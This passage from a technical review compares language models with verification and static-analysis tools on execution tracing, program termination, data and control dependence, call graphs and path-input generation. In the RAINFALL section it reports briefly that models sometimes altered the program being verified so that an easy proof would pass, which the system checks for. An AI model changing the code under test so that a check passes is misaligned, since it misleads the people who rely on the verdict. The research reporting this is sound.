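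The researchers then added a third measure, the amount of data held at each step summed over the whole run. The first two figures rose to 1.21 and 1.18, and both were now statistically significant. The third was 0.86, as if more data made errors rarer. Results often shift like this when measures are closely related. Here, the number of steps and the sum have a correlation of 0.93, because longer runs accumulate larger sums.

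This analysis can't rule out an effect of length either. Controlling for the four questions removed the average difference between shorter and longer inputs, which is the clearest sign that length might matter. That left only the variation between programs within each question, and those programs differ in many ways besides length. A better test would repeat the same work more times while keeping the branches, the size of the numbers and the form of the answer fixed. The researchers propose this for future benchmarks.

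### Are the steps right when the answer is right?

A correct output does not prove that the model followed the run. It may have found a shortcut, or made two mistakes that cancelled out. This matters when a programmer reads the model's explanation to understand a bug.

In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to predict both outputs and intermediate values. They used programming problems with several correct solutions each, and counted a problem as solved only if a model correctly predicted every output of every solution. They also recorded execution traces and had models write 243 questions about them; people then checked the questions. One asks what value a loop stores when it multiplies 5 by 2, adds 1 and keeps the last digit.

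When GPT-5 responded directly, it solved 84.6% of the problems but correctly answered only 19.0% of the questions about intermediate values. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.5% and 9.7%. Gao and colleagues call this "superficial execution" and conclude that the models reach correct outputs without following the steps. When they asked GPT-5 to work step by step, it solved 87.9% of the problems and correctly answered 64.9% of the questions about intermediate values.

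There are reasons to doubt their conclusion. The models answered the questions about intermediate values separately, so a wrong answer there doesn't show that the model used a wrong value when it predicted the output. Claude 3.7, an older model, got 61.9% of these questions right when answering directly but solved only 12.1% of the problems, so GPT-5's 19.0% may reflect how it responded to the prompt more than its ability. When the models worked step by step, seven of the eight scored between 63% and 68% on intermediate values, although the share of problems they solved ranged from 34% to 88%. The similar scores suggest that some of the questions were unclear or that the scoring rejected valid answers.

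Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) examined the models' written reasoning steps in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*. They tested DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on 427 programs with 12 inputs each. The models were right 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the programs and the kind of input. Three of the researchers then read the failures and marked where each first went wrong.

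Almost half of the failures on valid inputs were calculation errors. Gemini, for instance, added 2, 3, 1 and 4/2, got 9 instead of 8, and carried the error into later values. Mistakes about which branch to take or when a loop ends were much less common. Giving the models results from a tool corrected 58% of the calculation errors, so an agent that can run even a simple calculator should avoid many of them.

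In about 8% of the failures, the steps were right but the final answer was wrong. In one case, Gemini correctly worked out the string "aaayyyaba" but answered "aaayyyaab". A programmer who read only the explanation would have found nothing wrong. Abdollahi and colleagues did not examine the correct answers, so their study doesn't show how many of those came from faulty steps.

### Training a model on execution traces

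In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) trained the Code World Model on execution traces from more than 120 million Python functions, including the values of local variables at each step. Given a function and an input, the model can write such a trace itself. It uses a fixed format, which makes each step easy to check.

On CRUXEval's short functions, about 97% of the states in the model's traces exactly matched the real run, as did about 97% of its predictions of which line would run next. It got 87.7% of the outputs right when it wrote a full trace in the fixed format. For this model, correct outputs mostly come with correct steps. It was more accurate when it reasoned in ordinary language, getting 94.3% right, but this took more than twice as much text. When it had to answer at once, it got 66.6% right.

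To see what the traces contributed, the team trained several smaller models on different mixtures of data:

| Training data | CRUXEval outputs | CRUXEval inputs | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| With records of real code changes | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| The same plus execution traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| The same plus records of agents at work | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from Python projects that a model has to fix. The records of agents at work raised the score on these problems by almost 4 points but barely changed output prediction. The traces improved only output prediction. Besides predicting values, fixing a bug involves finding the right file, understanding the bug report and writing the change.

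*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined where the full-sized Code World Model goes wrong on longer runs. In one test, a program reassigns values among five variables 8 to 128 times. The model's accuracy fell sharply beyond 64 steps, and GPT-5's also fell as the runs got longer. Most of the Code World Model's failures began when it copied the next line of the program incorrectly. It then applied the wrong line to the state, and everything after that was wrong. When Rahmani inserted the correct line at each step, the model still had the right final state 90% of the time after 128 steps, or about 99.92% accuracy per step. So it could update values reliably, and its main weakness was keeping its place in the code.

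Another of Rahmani's tests shows how badly the compounding formula can fail. Rahmani chose 15 functions that change a piece of text. When the model applied one of them, it was right 95.3% of the time. If the errors were independent, it should have been right 91% of the time with two functions in a row, but it was right 75% of the time. With five, it was right 25% of the time instead of the predicted 79%. But the model made no mistakes on 70 programs that chained five operations on numbers, lists and other kinds of data.

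Rahmani's explanation is that language models read text in chunks of several characters, and the same characters can fall into different chunks when their neighbours change. The model reads "-." as one chunk when it stands alone but not within "a-.-.b", so it can fail to find "-." there. Each operation on a text can regroup the characters and make the next operation harder. At least for this model, programs that handle names, addresses or file paths may therefore be harder than programs that handle numbers.

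### Loops and values in real projects

Contest programs are short, self-contained and full of loops, while code in ordinary software depends more on other functions and on complicated data. For *CodeSense*, Roy, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected code from 744 Python, C and Java projects, ran it and recorded the values. One function turns the text "v0.1.1" into the numbers 0, 1 and 1. They asked models how many times its loop repeats, what a variable holds during the second pass, and what it holds after the loop.

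Roy and colleagues tested 14 models from 2024 and early 2025, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and many small open models. Of the three things the models had to predict, values after a loop were the hardest and the number of passes was the easiest. Roy and colleagues suggest that models often read the number of passes directly from the code, as in `range(100)`. The state after the loop was also the hardest question for all four models with high reasoning in the October 2026 benchmark.

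The older models struggled even without loops. Given a function's input, none predicted the result of its first statement more than half the time in Python, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were right less than 30% of the time in C. Arithmetic and calls to other functions were the hardest to predict. These figures are weak evidence about current models, and most of the prompts called for only the answer.

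Reviewers do not always need an exact value, though. A rough category is enough for many bugs, such as one that occurs only when a list is empty. Roy and colleagues also asked models to predict categories, such as "above 10" for a number or "empty" for a list. After seeing three examples, all the models did better at this than at predicting exact values. The best of the small open models chose the right category 78% of the time, compared with 17% for random choice.

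In *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder real code is. They combined functions from CRUXEval and similar tests with functions from popular Python projects, then sorted them into a simpler and a more complex group using nine measures, including how deeply loops and conditions are nested and how many other functions the code calls. Every function from the existing tests fell into the simpler group. Ten models, half of them with reasoning, did worse on the complex group in every task. Their average performance dropped by 36% when predicting outputs, 21% when predicting values in loops and 49% when predicting which branch a run takes. Nested loops and conditions caused the most difficulty. The models also failed more often when a function called another that called a third, because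 they had to carry values through several pieces of code at once.

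## Deciding whether a program ever stops

Following single runs of a program can't settle whether it always stops. No method can settle this for every program, but verification tools can for many. These tools try to prove or disprove a stated property for every possible run, and their developers have compared them each year since 2012 in the Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP). The 2025 edition evaluated 62 tools and used 33,353 tasks written in C (Beyer and Strejček, *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation*, 2025).

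One category of the contest asks whether a program terminates, meaning that it stops on every input. Sultan and colleagues gave the 2,328 C programs in this category to five language models and compared the results with the three best tools of 2025, PROTON, UAutomizer and AProVE. About two thirds of the programs terminate. The shortest is 45 tokens long (tokens are the chunks of text a model reads), the longest almost 97,000, and the average about 6,000. One of the short ones, slightly simplified, looks like this:

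```
int i = any_int();       /* could be any whole number */
while (i < 0) {
    if (i != -5) {
        i = i + 1;
    }
}
```

If `i` starts at −3, it counts up to 0 and the loop stops. If `i` starts at −8, it counts up to −5 and stays there, so the loop runs forever. The right answer is "does not terminate", because a program terminates only if it stops on every input.

The models could answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". If they answered "does not terminate", they also had to supply a witness, which is evidence that another program can check. The witness was a graph of an infinite path. Each step in the graph corresponds to a line of code, and the last step leads back to an earlier point. In the example, the path enters the loop with `i` at −5, skips the addition and returns to the top. UAutomizer, which can check witnesses as well as produce them, then tested whether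 the program could follow the path forever.

### What the scoring rule demands

Sultan and colleagues used the contest's own points:

| Answer | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Terminates" | +2 | −32 |
| "Does not terminate" | +1 with a valid witness, 0 without | −16 |

"Unknown" always scores 0. The largest penalty is for calling a program safe when it can hang, since someone might then release it.

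Suppose a model thinks that a program terminates with probability p. If it answers "terminates", its expected score is

- 2p − 32(1 − p) = 34p − 32

Because one wrong "terminates" cancels 16 right ones, the expected score for answering "terminates" is above zero only if the probability of being right is more than 32/34, or about 94%. Below that, the model does better to answer "unknown".

For "does not terminate", the threshold also depends on the witness. Let q be the probability that the program can run forever, and v the probability that the witness is valid if the verdict is right. The expected score is

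- qv − 16(1 − q)

which is above zero only if q is more than 16 / (16 + v). A model whose witnesses are always valid again needs about 94% confidence. At 41%, the rate that GPT-5 achieved, it needs 97.5%, and one false alarm cancels about 39 right verdicts. A model that can't produce valid witnesses at all can only lose points by answering.

The prompt included a warning that wrong answers lose points and that a wrong "terminates" loses the most, along with an instruction to answer "unknown" if unsure. It didn't include the point values, so the models couldn't calculate these thresholds.

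A correct answer of "terminates" earned two points in the contest without any proof, so a lucky guess scored as much as a proved answer. Beyer and Strejček report in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (2026) that this was still true a year later, when the contest checked such proofs only on a trial basis and left them out of the score. The tools don't always have a proof either. Sultan and colleagues say that PROTON falls back on checks that give high confidence that a program terminates.

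The total score also depends heavily on a few programs. SV-COMP divides the category into four groups and gives each the same weight, but the smallest group has 34 programs and the largest about 1,820. A program in the smallest group, which tests arithmetic on individual bits, counts about 54 times as much as one in the largest. Wrongly answering "terminates" for one program in the smallest group lowers the total by about 550 points, out of a possible 4,079.

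### What voting did for strong and weak models

Each model answered every program 20 times. Sultan and colleagues first scored single answers picked at random. Then they picked ten of the 20 and accepted a verdict only if all ten agreed, ignoring an occasional "unknown". Otherwise they recorded "unknown". All the models except GPT-4o used reasoning mode.

| Model or tool | Score, one answer | Score, ten-answer vote | "Unknown", one answer | "Unknown" after vote |
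|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 3,685 | | | |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 0.3% | 8% |
| UAutomizer | 3,334 | | | |
| Code World Model | 1,491 | 3,129 | 6% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 2% | 23% |
| AProVE | 2,219 | | | |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 26% | 30% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than every tool but PROTON with the vote, but below UAutomizer with single answers. GPT-4o's single answers scored far below zero, which is worse than always answering "unknown".

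The vote filters out answers that the model does not give consistently. If a model gets a program wrong in half its attempts, the chance that ten attempts are all wrong is about 1 in 1,000. But if it gets the program wrong 95% of the time, all ten are wrong about 60% of the time, so the vote does little to catch mistakes the model makes consistently. The vote also discards right answers. A model that is right about a program 90% of the time passes the vote on it only 35% of the time.

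Weaker models changed their answers more often, so their scores rose more. Qwen3-32B's score rose by almost 2,700 points because it now answered "unknown" on nearly a quarter of the programs. GPT-5 rarely changed its answers, and its score rose by about 300 points.

Sultan and colleagues also calculated F1 scores with "unknown" counted as a mistake, which makes the vote look worse. On programs that can run forever, the vote lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 score from 0.96 to 0.89 and the Code World Model's from 0.80 to 0.63. GPT-5's fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. Whether the vote is worthwhile depends on what happens to the undecided programs. If a person has to read them, reviewing a quarter of the code may be worse than accepting an occasional wrong verdict.

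The exact ranking is not very reliable. GPT-5 finished 165 points behind PROTON and 186 ahead of UAutomizer, but a single wrong "terminates" in the smallest group would lower a score by about three times either gap. Sultan and colleagues also chose ten votes because that number gave the best balance, apparently on the same programs, which may favour the models slightly. These details have much less effect on the finding that the best models scored in the same range as specialised tools.

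### Right verdicts without valid proofs

When GPT-5 correctly answered "does not terminate", its witness was valid only 41% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached 41%, the Code World Model 31%, GPT-4o 27% and Qwen3-32B 25%.

Few of these failures were formatting errors. GPT-5 and GPT-4o made none, and the Code World Model, which made the most, got the format wrong only about a quarter of the time. Usually the graph was well formed but described a path that the program can't follow forever. In one attempt at the example above, the Code World Model drew a cycle that runs `i = i + 1` on every pass. The program can't repeat that cycle forever, because `i` either reaches 0, which ends the loop, or reaches −5, where the program skips the addition. The verdict was right, but a programmer who relied on this witness would have looked at the wrong line.

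The missing proofs barely lowered the total scores. A valid witness adds at most one point, and most of the programs that need one are probably in the largest group, where each point adds about a third of a point to the total. In the 2026 contest, which uses the same four groups, SV-COMP lists 716 of the 800 non-terminating programs in the largest group.

The 41% figure may be somewhat too low. The contest accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it, whereas Sultan and colleagues used only UAutomizer. The witnesses that failed also came from longer programs. For GPT-5, those programs averaged about 10,400 tokens, compared with 4,900 for programs with valid witnesses. A longer program gives the model more chances to make a mistake, and it may also be harder for the validator to handle.

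### Asking for the inputs that cause the hang

The graph format is elaborate, so Sultan and colleagues tried a simpler one. They asked for a logical condition that describes every input on which the program runs forever. For the example, the right condition is `i <= -5`.

The test used 40 short non-terminating programs with at most two unknown inputs. One person wrote the right condition for each program, and four others checked separate portions and agreed every time. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, then tested whether the model's condition was equivalent to the human one, so `x < 10` and `x <= 9` counted as the same answer for whole numbers.

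| Model | Condition right, one try | Condition right within three tries | Graph valid, one try | Graph valid within three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 96% | 80% | 83% |
| Code World Model | 82% | 96% | 75% | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 94% | 77% | 83% |

The models did better with conditions, although a condition must cover every input that makes the program run forever and a graph needs only one infinite path. But the prompt for conditions included the fact that the program can run forever, while the graph task also required the models to decide whether it can. The graphs were also valid far more often on these short programs than on the full set, so the format can't be the main reason for the low rates on the full set.

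A model could be right in one answer format and wrong in the other on the same program. In one program, `i` moves towards 0 from any starting value from −5 to 5, then stays there forever. The Code World Model drew a valid graph of the loop at 0, but gave the condition for running forever as `i = 0`, omitting the ten other starting values that lead there.

Sultan and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 another 40 programs, whose conditions involve squares and products. It was right 77% of the time on the first try and 87% within three tries. Most of its wrong answers were conditions that either covered only some of the bad inputs or ignored a check the program makes before the loop.

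A condition alone doesn't prove that a program hangs. Z3 could check these answers only because someone had already worked out the correct ones. For a new program, a verification tool would still have to confirm that the inputs the condition describes cause a hang.

### Long programs and several threads

Every model scored lower on longer programs. The programs GPT-5 correctly said would terminate averaged about 4,400 tokens, while those it wrongly said would terminate averaged 13,500. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever answered "unknown", and the programs for which it did averaged about 16,100 tokens. Longer programs tend to have more branches and variables, and Sultan and colleagues don't claim that length itself causes the errors.

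GPT-5's error rate also varied by kind of program. It made almost no errors on simple tests of loops, arrays and recursion (functions that call themselves). It failed on 15% of a set of multi-threaded programs, in which several sequences of steps run at the same time and can interleave in many ways. In most of those failures, GPT-5 answered that a program could run forever when it always stops. The multi-threaded set makes up about 6% of the benchmark, so it accounts for roughly 20 failures. The largest set, with about 26% of the programs, accounts for about eight. GPT-5 failed on every program in a set based on the encryption library OpenSSL, but that set is very small.

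### Could the models have remembered the answers?

SV-COMP publishes its programs with the correct answers, so the models may have seen both in training. Sultan and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the results, for several reasons. The models could state conditions in a format that does not exist online for these programs. They did worse on longer code, and GPT-4o, which had no reasoning mode, did much worse than the others. Renaming functions and variables in a separate set of Python programs did not lower the scores.

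The conditions are the best evidence, because the models had no published answer to recall. But they cover only 80 programs, and those in the original set were short. The other reasons are weaker. A model may remember short programs better than long ones, so memorisation could also explain why performance drops with length. GPT-4o differs from the other models in more than reasoning, including its training data. The test with new names also used different programs.

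Sultan and colleagues also count the invalid witnesses as evidence against memorisation, since a model that had memorised the verdicts should have memorised the proofs too. But a model could memorise a one-word verdict without the path that supports it, much as the contaminated models in *RustMizan* kept their yes-or-no answers but lost the location of the flaw. GPT-5's near-perfect verdicts and mostly invalid witnesses are therefore consistent with either memorisation or its absence.

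Rewriting the programs without changing their behaviour, or writing new ones, would help separate the two. Sultan and colleagues leave both to future work, along with tests on programs deliberately altered to mislead the models. Their results therefore apply to the contest's published code, and GPT-5 may do worse on code it hasn't seen.

### No official contest entry

The models and the tools were tested under different conditions. SV-COMP gives a tool 15 minutes of processor time, four processor cores and 15 gigabytes of memory for each program. The models ran on specialised hardware or on their companies' servers, and the vote needed ten answers per program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read about 10,500 tokens and wrote about 1,400 for each answer, and GPT-5's interface did not show how much reasoning it did. Sultan and colleagues do not try to compare the resources used.

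None of these results came from an official SV-COMP entry. The competition's *Submission* page requires a public, self-contained archive that anyone may run, and an "ai" label for tools that use a language model. GPT-5 runs only on its provider's servers, so it probably could not enter in its present form.

The scores also cannot be ranked against the 2026 results, because the contest changed its programs. On the 2,146 programs used in 2026, PROTON won with 3,368 of a possible 3,734 points, ahead of UAutomizer with 2,616 and AProVE with 2,077. PROTON earned about 90% of the possible points in both years, but UAutomizer's share fell from 82% to 70%, so the two sets of programs differ in difficulty for at least some tools.

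The 2026 winner, PROTON 2.1, itself uses a language model. According to *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), PROTON's developers trained a small version of Meta's Llama, with about a billion parameters, to suggest termination arguments.

### Letting a tool check the model's argument

A standard way to prove that a loop stops is to find a ranking function, a quantity that falls on every pass and can't fall forever. In the Zune code, `count` falls by 365 or 366 on every pass unless the year is a leap year and `count` is exactly 366, in which case it stays the same and the loop never ends. If a model proposed `count` as the ranking function, a verification tool could reject it and give that case as a counterexample.

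Li and colleagues built a system called RAINFALL on this principle. A language model proposes a ranking function, and UAutomizer checks it. One of their examples is this loop:

```
while (x > 0) {
    x = x - y;
    y = y + 1;
}
```

If `y` starts below zero, `x` grows at first, so `x` isn't a ranking function. No formula ax + by + c is one either. Each pass lowers the formula by ay − b, which can't be positive for every y unless a is 0. If a is 0, the formula depends only on y and falls below zero while x can still be large. The proof needs both −y, which falls on every pass at first, and x, which falls once y is positive and keeps falling until the loop ends.

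The model writes its proposal into marked places in the program. RAINFALL checks that the rest of the code is unchanged and that the proposal covers every condition of a valid proof. UAutomizer then tries to prove that those conditions hold. RAINFALL checks for changes because models sometimes altered the program. Replacing `x = x - y` with `x = x - 1`, for instance, gives an easy proof, but for a different program. When a check fails, the model receives the reason and tries again. If it proposes x − 2 where the proof needs x, UAutomizer can return a case where the argument fails, such as x = 1 and y = 1.

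Li and colleagues tested RAINFALL on 358 terminating programs, some of which appear twice. With the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it proved that 333 of them terminate, compared with 311 for PROTON 2.1, 283 for UAutomizer and 282 for AProVE. Between them, RAINFALL and PROTON 2.1 proved 346. With the newer GPT-5.5, RAINFALL proved more programs than with DeepSeek and took less time.

These programs also come from SV-COMP, so the models may have seen them. That matters less here, because a remembered proof that passes the check is as good as a new one. But the test is narrower than the contest. Each program has a single loop, the proofs ignore the possibility that numbers grow too large for the computer to store, and RAINFALL doesn't look for infinite paths. If RAINFALL finds no proof, it returns "unknown".

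SV-COMP plans to require checked termination proofs from 2027. An answer of "terminates" without a proof would then presumably score nothing, and GPT-5 got most of its points from such answers.

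## Data flow, calls and execution paths compared with static analysers

Besides whether a program always stops, static analysers compute many narrower facts about its possible runs, such as which values can end up in a network message. Judging whether a program is secure often depends on these facts, and researchers have also asked language models to work them out.

### What an analyser works out from ten lines

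The function `report` below sends a message over the network. `token` is a secret password, and `level` is a whole number that controls what the message contains.

```
1   def plain(text):
2       return text
3   def mask(text):
4       return "***"
5   def report(token, level):
6       clean = mask
7       if level > 2:
8           clean = plain
9       if level < 5:
10          send(clean(token))
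```

The program sends three asterisks if `level` is 2 or less, the password if it is 3 or 4, and nothing if it is 5 or more. A tester who tried only 1 and 9 would see no leak.

A data dependence links a value to the earlier values used to compute it. To find these links, an analyser records which variables each line sets and reads, then follows every order in which the lines could run. On line 10, `clean` may hold the value from line 6 or the one from line 8, so the message depends on both lines. The analyser also has to look inside the two functions to find that `plain` passes the password on and `mask` drops it. Otherwise it would over-approximate and raise a false alarm about a program that only used `mask`.

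Flow-insensitive analysers save time by ignoring the order of the lines. If lines 7 and 8 came at the end of `report`, `plain` could no longer affect the message, but these analysers would still report the leak.

A control dependence links a line to the tests that decide whether it runs. Line 8 depends on the test on line 7, and line 10 on the test on line 9. Line 9 doesn't depend on line 7, because it runs either way. To find these dependences, the analyser builds a control-flow graph, which records which lines can follow which. It then looks for lines that always run after one outcome of a test but may be skipped after the other. If line 8 were an early exit such as `return`, lines 9 and 10 would depend on line 7 as well.

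Information flow combines the two kinds of dependence. The program never copies `level` into the message, but `level` determines which function produces the message, so anyone who reads it learns something about `level`.

The call graph records which functions can call which. Here `report` can call `mask`, `plain` and `send`, although no line calls `plain` by name. PyCG, an analyser for Python, finds such calls by tracking which functions each variable can refer to. Like other analysers, it can't reliably follow code that a program runs with `eval`.

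Symbolic execution finds which inputs lead to a given path by treating the inputs as unknowns and collecting the conditions along the path. The path through lines 8 and 10 requires `level > 2` and `level < 5`, and a solver such as Z3 can return 3 as an example. A path that skips both lines would need a `level` of at most 2 and at least 5, so no run can follow it. Checking paths removes some false alarms. If line 9 tested `level < 2`, the password could never leak, but an analyser that tracked only data dependence would still report a leak.

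The cost is that each branch can double the number of paths, so 30 branches in a row can give about a billion. Solvers also struggle with complicated data and with calls to outside libraries, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*

A mistake about any of these facts can change a security verdict. A model that accounted for line 6 but missed line 8 would conclude that `report` sends only asterisks, and a company might then accept a package that leaks passwords. Reporting a flow that doesn't exist wastes an analyst's time. A list of all the data that can reach the network can rule out a leak only if it is complete, because a missing item may be the password.

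### Dependence within one function

*CoRe* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on data dependence, control dependence and information flow. (It is unrelated to the similarly named benchmark by Gao and colleagues.) It used 180 functions of 21 to 100 lines from programming contests, 60 each in Python, Java and C/C++. It excluded functions that call others in the same program, so it doesn't cover call graphs. A simple analyser drafted the answers, and two researchers checked them, each spending about 37 minutes per function.

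The models had to say whether one value or line influences another and, if so, give the chain of steps between them. In a separate task, they had to list everything that influences a given value or line. These are the results for seven of the models on a subset of 1,584 questions:

| Model | Influence or not (F1) | Chain fully correct | List fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7 | 84.0% | 50.3% |
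| o3 | 92.6 | 72.8% | 42.6% |
| o4-mini | 86.7 | 60.4% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.2 | 58.4% | 31.8% |
| Claude 3.7 | 82.1 | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 74.2 | 43.6% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.9 | 28.5% | 3.3% |

The F1 scores for recognising an influence make the models look better than they are, because always answering "yes" would score about 64. Llama's 68.9 therefore shows little ability. GPT-4o and Llama are the only models in the table without a reasoning mode.

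The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a complete and correct list only half the time. It did so for 76% of the questions about control dependence, 49% of those about data dependence and 27% of those about information flow. Xie and colleagues consider information flow the hardest because a model has to combine the other two. But the lists also differ in length, averaging about 4, 8 and 17 items respectively. If the model found each item independently, its scores would imply a 91% to 93% chance of finding each one in all three cases, so list length could explain most of the difference. This estimate is rough because lists of the same kind vary in length and one wrong extra item also makes an answer incorrect.

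An older study, *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code* (2024), also found that models handled control dependence better than data dependence. It suggests this is because words such as `if` clearly mark control dependence. In one example, the model MagicCoder found several control dependences but answered that the code had no data dependence.

Complicated control flow lowered scores more than length did. In Xie and colleagues' test, the share of chains that models got right was 9 to 16 points lower for the longest functions than for the shortest, and 24 to 45 points lower for functions with many conditions than for those with few. Early exits lowered the share of correct lists by up to 22 points.

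Models also did badly when a later line influences an earlier one, as happens in loops. In the Zune code, the subtraction inside the loop affects the test at the top on the next pass. Claude 3.7's F1 score was almost 50 points lower on such questions than on those where an earlier line influences a later one.

When the researchers asked only whether an influence exists, without asking for the chain, the models raised fewer false alarms but missed more real influences. A reviewer who asks a model to back up its warnings may therefore get more false ones.

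CoRe doesn't show whether an analyser would do better. Xie and colleagues say that tools such as CodeQL mostly analyse a translated form of the program, whose values don't correspond directly to source-code variables. They also knew of no practical tool that derives these facts accurately for Python.

### Call graphs and types

Venkatesh, Sunil and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Large Language Models for Type and Call Graph*, did compare models with analysers, using Python and JavaScript code. They tested 24 models from 2024 or earlier on small programs that each exercise one feature of the language. Besides call graphs, they asked for types, which say what kind of data a variable holds, such as text or a whole number. The table gives the share of answers that matched the right ones for the two best models on most of the tests:

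| Task | Analyser | Mistral Large | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python calls | PyCG, 95.0% | 86.5% | 81.1% |
| Python calls with line numbers | HeaderGen, 91.3% | 28.6% | 20.7% |
| JavaScript calls | Jelly, 82.2% | 76.8% | 75.7% |
| Python types, 860 questions | HeaderGen, 65.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Python types, 77,268 questions | HeaderGen, 65.7% | 97.0% | 96.1% |

The analysers were better at finding calls, and the models were better at finding types. A model can often infer a type from a name or from knowing a common function, such as `len`, which always returns a whole number. But to build a call graph, it has to follow every assignment that could change which function a variable refers to.

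In the study's match rates for calls, a list that leaves out a call can still count as a match if everything on it is correct. A stricter measure is the number of programs in which a tool or model missed no calls. In Python, PyCG missed none in 110 of 126 programs, Mistral Large in 79 and GPT-4o in 75. In JavaScript, Jelly missed none in 85 of 126, GPT-4o in 64 and Mistral Large in 54. However, Jelly avoided false calls in slightly fewer JavaScript programs than Mistral Large did, 49 compared with 51.

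A tool that reports few or no calls can look precise on such tests. A small Google model, Gemma 2 9B, reported no false calls in 120 of the 126 Python programs but found all the real calls in only four. TAJS, an older JavaScript analyser, produced a similar pattern because it doesn't support newer features of the language and failed with an error on 102 of the 126 JavaScript programs.

PyCG and Mistral Large each made mistakes that the other avoided. When a program used Python's `update` method to replace a function stored in a dictionary, PyCG missed a call that Mistral Large found. Mistral Large failed to trace a function that another function returned through several intermediate steps, but PyCG traced it correctly.

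When the models also had to give the line number of each call, their scores fell sharply. Venkatesh and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to account for the order of the lines. But most of the programs come from the same collection as before, so miscounting lines may explain part of the drop.

Several things favour the analysers in this comparison. PyCG's developers wrote most of the Python call-graph tests, and some of the researchers who ran the study built HeaderGen. None of the models used a reasoning mode, and the researchers ran the open ones in a compressed form to save memory. Jelly also gathers hints by partly running the code, so it isn't a purely static analyser. But the Python call tests contain no branches or loops, which probably makes them easier for models than ordinary software. The Python analysers were much faster than the models. PyCG processed all 126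 programs in 0.4 seconds, while Mistral Large took about nine minutes on a specialised processor. On the JavaScript programs, however, Jelly took somewhat longer than Mistral Large.

Su and McMillan (2025), in *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?*, reached a more negative conclusion with Java and C or C++ code. They asked GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini and two open models, CodeLlama 13B and the much smaller Jam, to produce call graphs, data flows and syntax trees, which show how the parts of the code fit together. All the models did poorly, although they were good at writing and summarising code. Extra training on the analysis tasks helped the open models with the simple ones but not the more complicated ones, and it didn't make them better at writing, translating or summarising code.

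Su and McMillan used the output of Doxygen for call graphs, Joern for data flows and srcML for syntax trees as the correct answers. The models' scores therefore measure agreement with these tools, and a model that answered correctly where a tool was wrong would lose points. Su and McMillan also didn't try to find the best prompts.

### Finding an input that takes a given path

A tester who wants to check a suspicious line needs an input that makes the program run it. *The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find such inputs and whether they can predict what a program does on a given input. Its benchmark, DexBench, has 445 pairs of questions about Python programs. In each pair, a model first lists the lines that run on a given input, then changes the input so that the program takes a branch it skipped. For a call to `report` with `level` set to 1,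 it would list the lines that run and then propose a value such as 3, which makes line 8 run.

The researchers tested 13 models. The table shows results for five of them on the simplest programs (298 functions from CRUXEval) and the most complex (47 from PythonSaga).

| Model | CRUXEval: lines | CRUXEval: new input | CRUXEval: both | PythonSaga: lines | PythonSaga: new input | PythonSaga: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
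| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.9% | 94.3% | 87.6% | 59.6% | 91.5% | 55.3% |
| Grok 4 | 85.6% | 93.0% | 79.9% | 55.3% | 93.6% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89.9% | 81.2% | 73.8% | 36.2% | 83.0% | 29.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 72.1% | 51.0% | 6.4% | 57.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 57.7% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 46.8% | 0.0% |

On complex programs, all five models were much better at finding a new input than at listing the lines. This is partly because of the scoring, which accepts any input that reaches the branch, so a lucky guess can succeed, while a single wrong line makes a list incorrect. Llama 3.2, a small model with three billion parameters, never listed the lines correctly but found 13% of the new inputs for CRUXEval.

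For the three best models, success on one question was almost unrelated to success on the other. GPT-5 Mini got both PythonSaga questions right 29.8% of the time, and multiplying its two separate scores gives 30.0%, the rate expected if they were independent. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, the product is also within one percentage point of the actual rate. If both answers came from the same understanding of the program, they should be right together more often than that. A correct account of one run is therefore weak evidence that the model knows what would make the program behave differently.

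Some failures had little to do with following code. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash often gave no new input or gave it in the wrong format. Claude Sonnet 4 more often misunderstood a built-in function, for example by confusing `split` with `splitlines`, which divides text into lines.

Wang and colleagues tested a harder version of the task. They ran 210 solutions to programming puzzles on the example inputs from the puzzle descriptions and recorded 509 paths, averaging 233 steps and 103 branch decisions. They then showed a model each path, including the outcome of every condition and the number of each loop iteration, and asked for an input that would make the program follow that path exactly.

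Of the 14 models, o4-mini did best, getting 65.6% of the paths right, just ahead of the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B (65.0%) and DeepSeek-R1 (64.4%). The best model without reasoning was GPT-4.1, with 46.8%. Reasoning made little difference on paths with fewer than 10 branch decisions. It helped most on paths with 10 to 50, where the best reasoning models stayed above 60%. Beyond 50, nearly all models were right less than 40% of the time.

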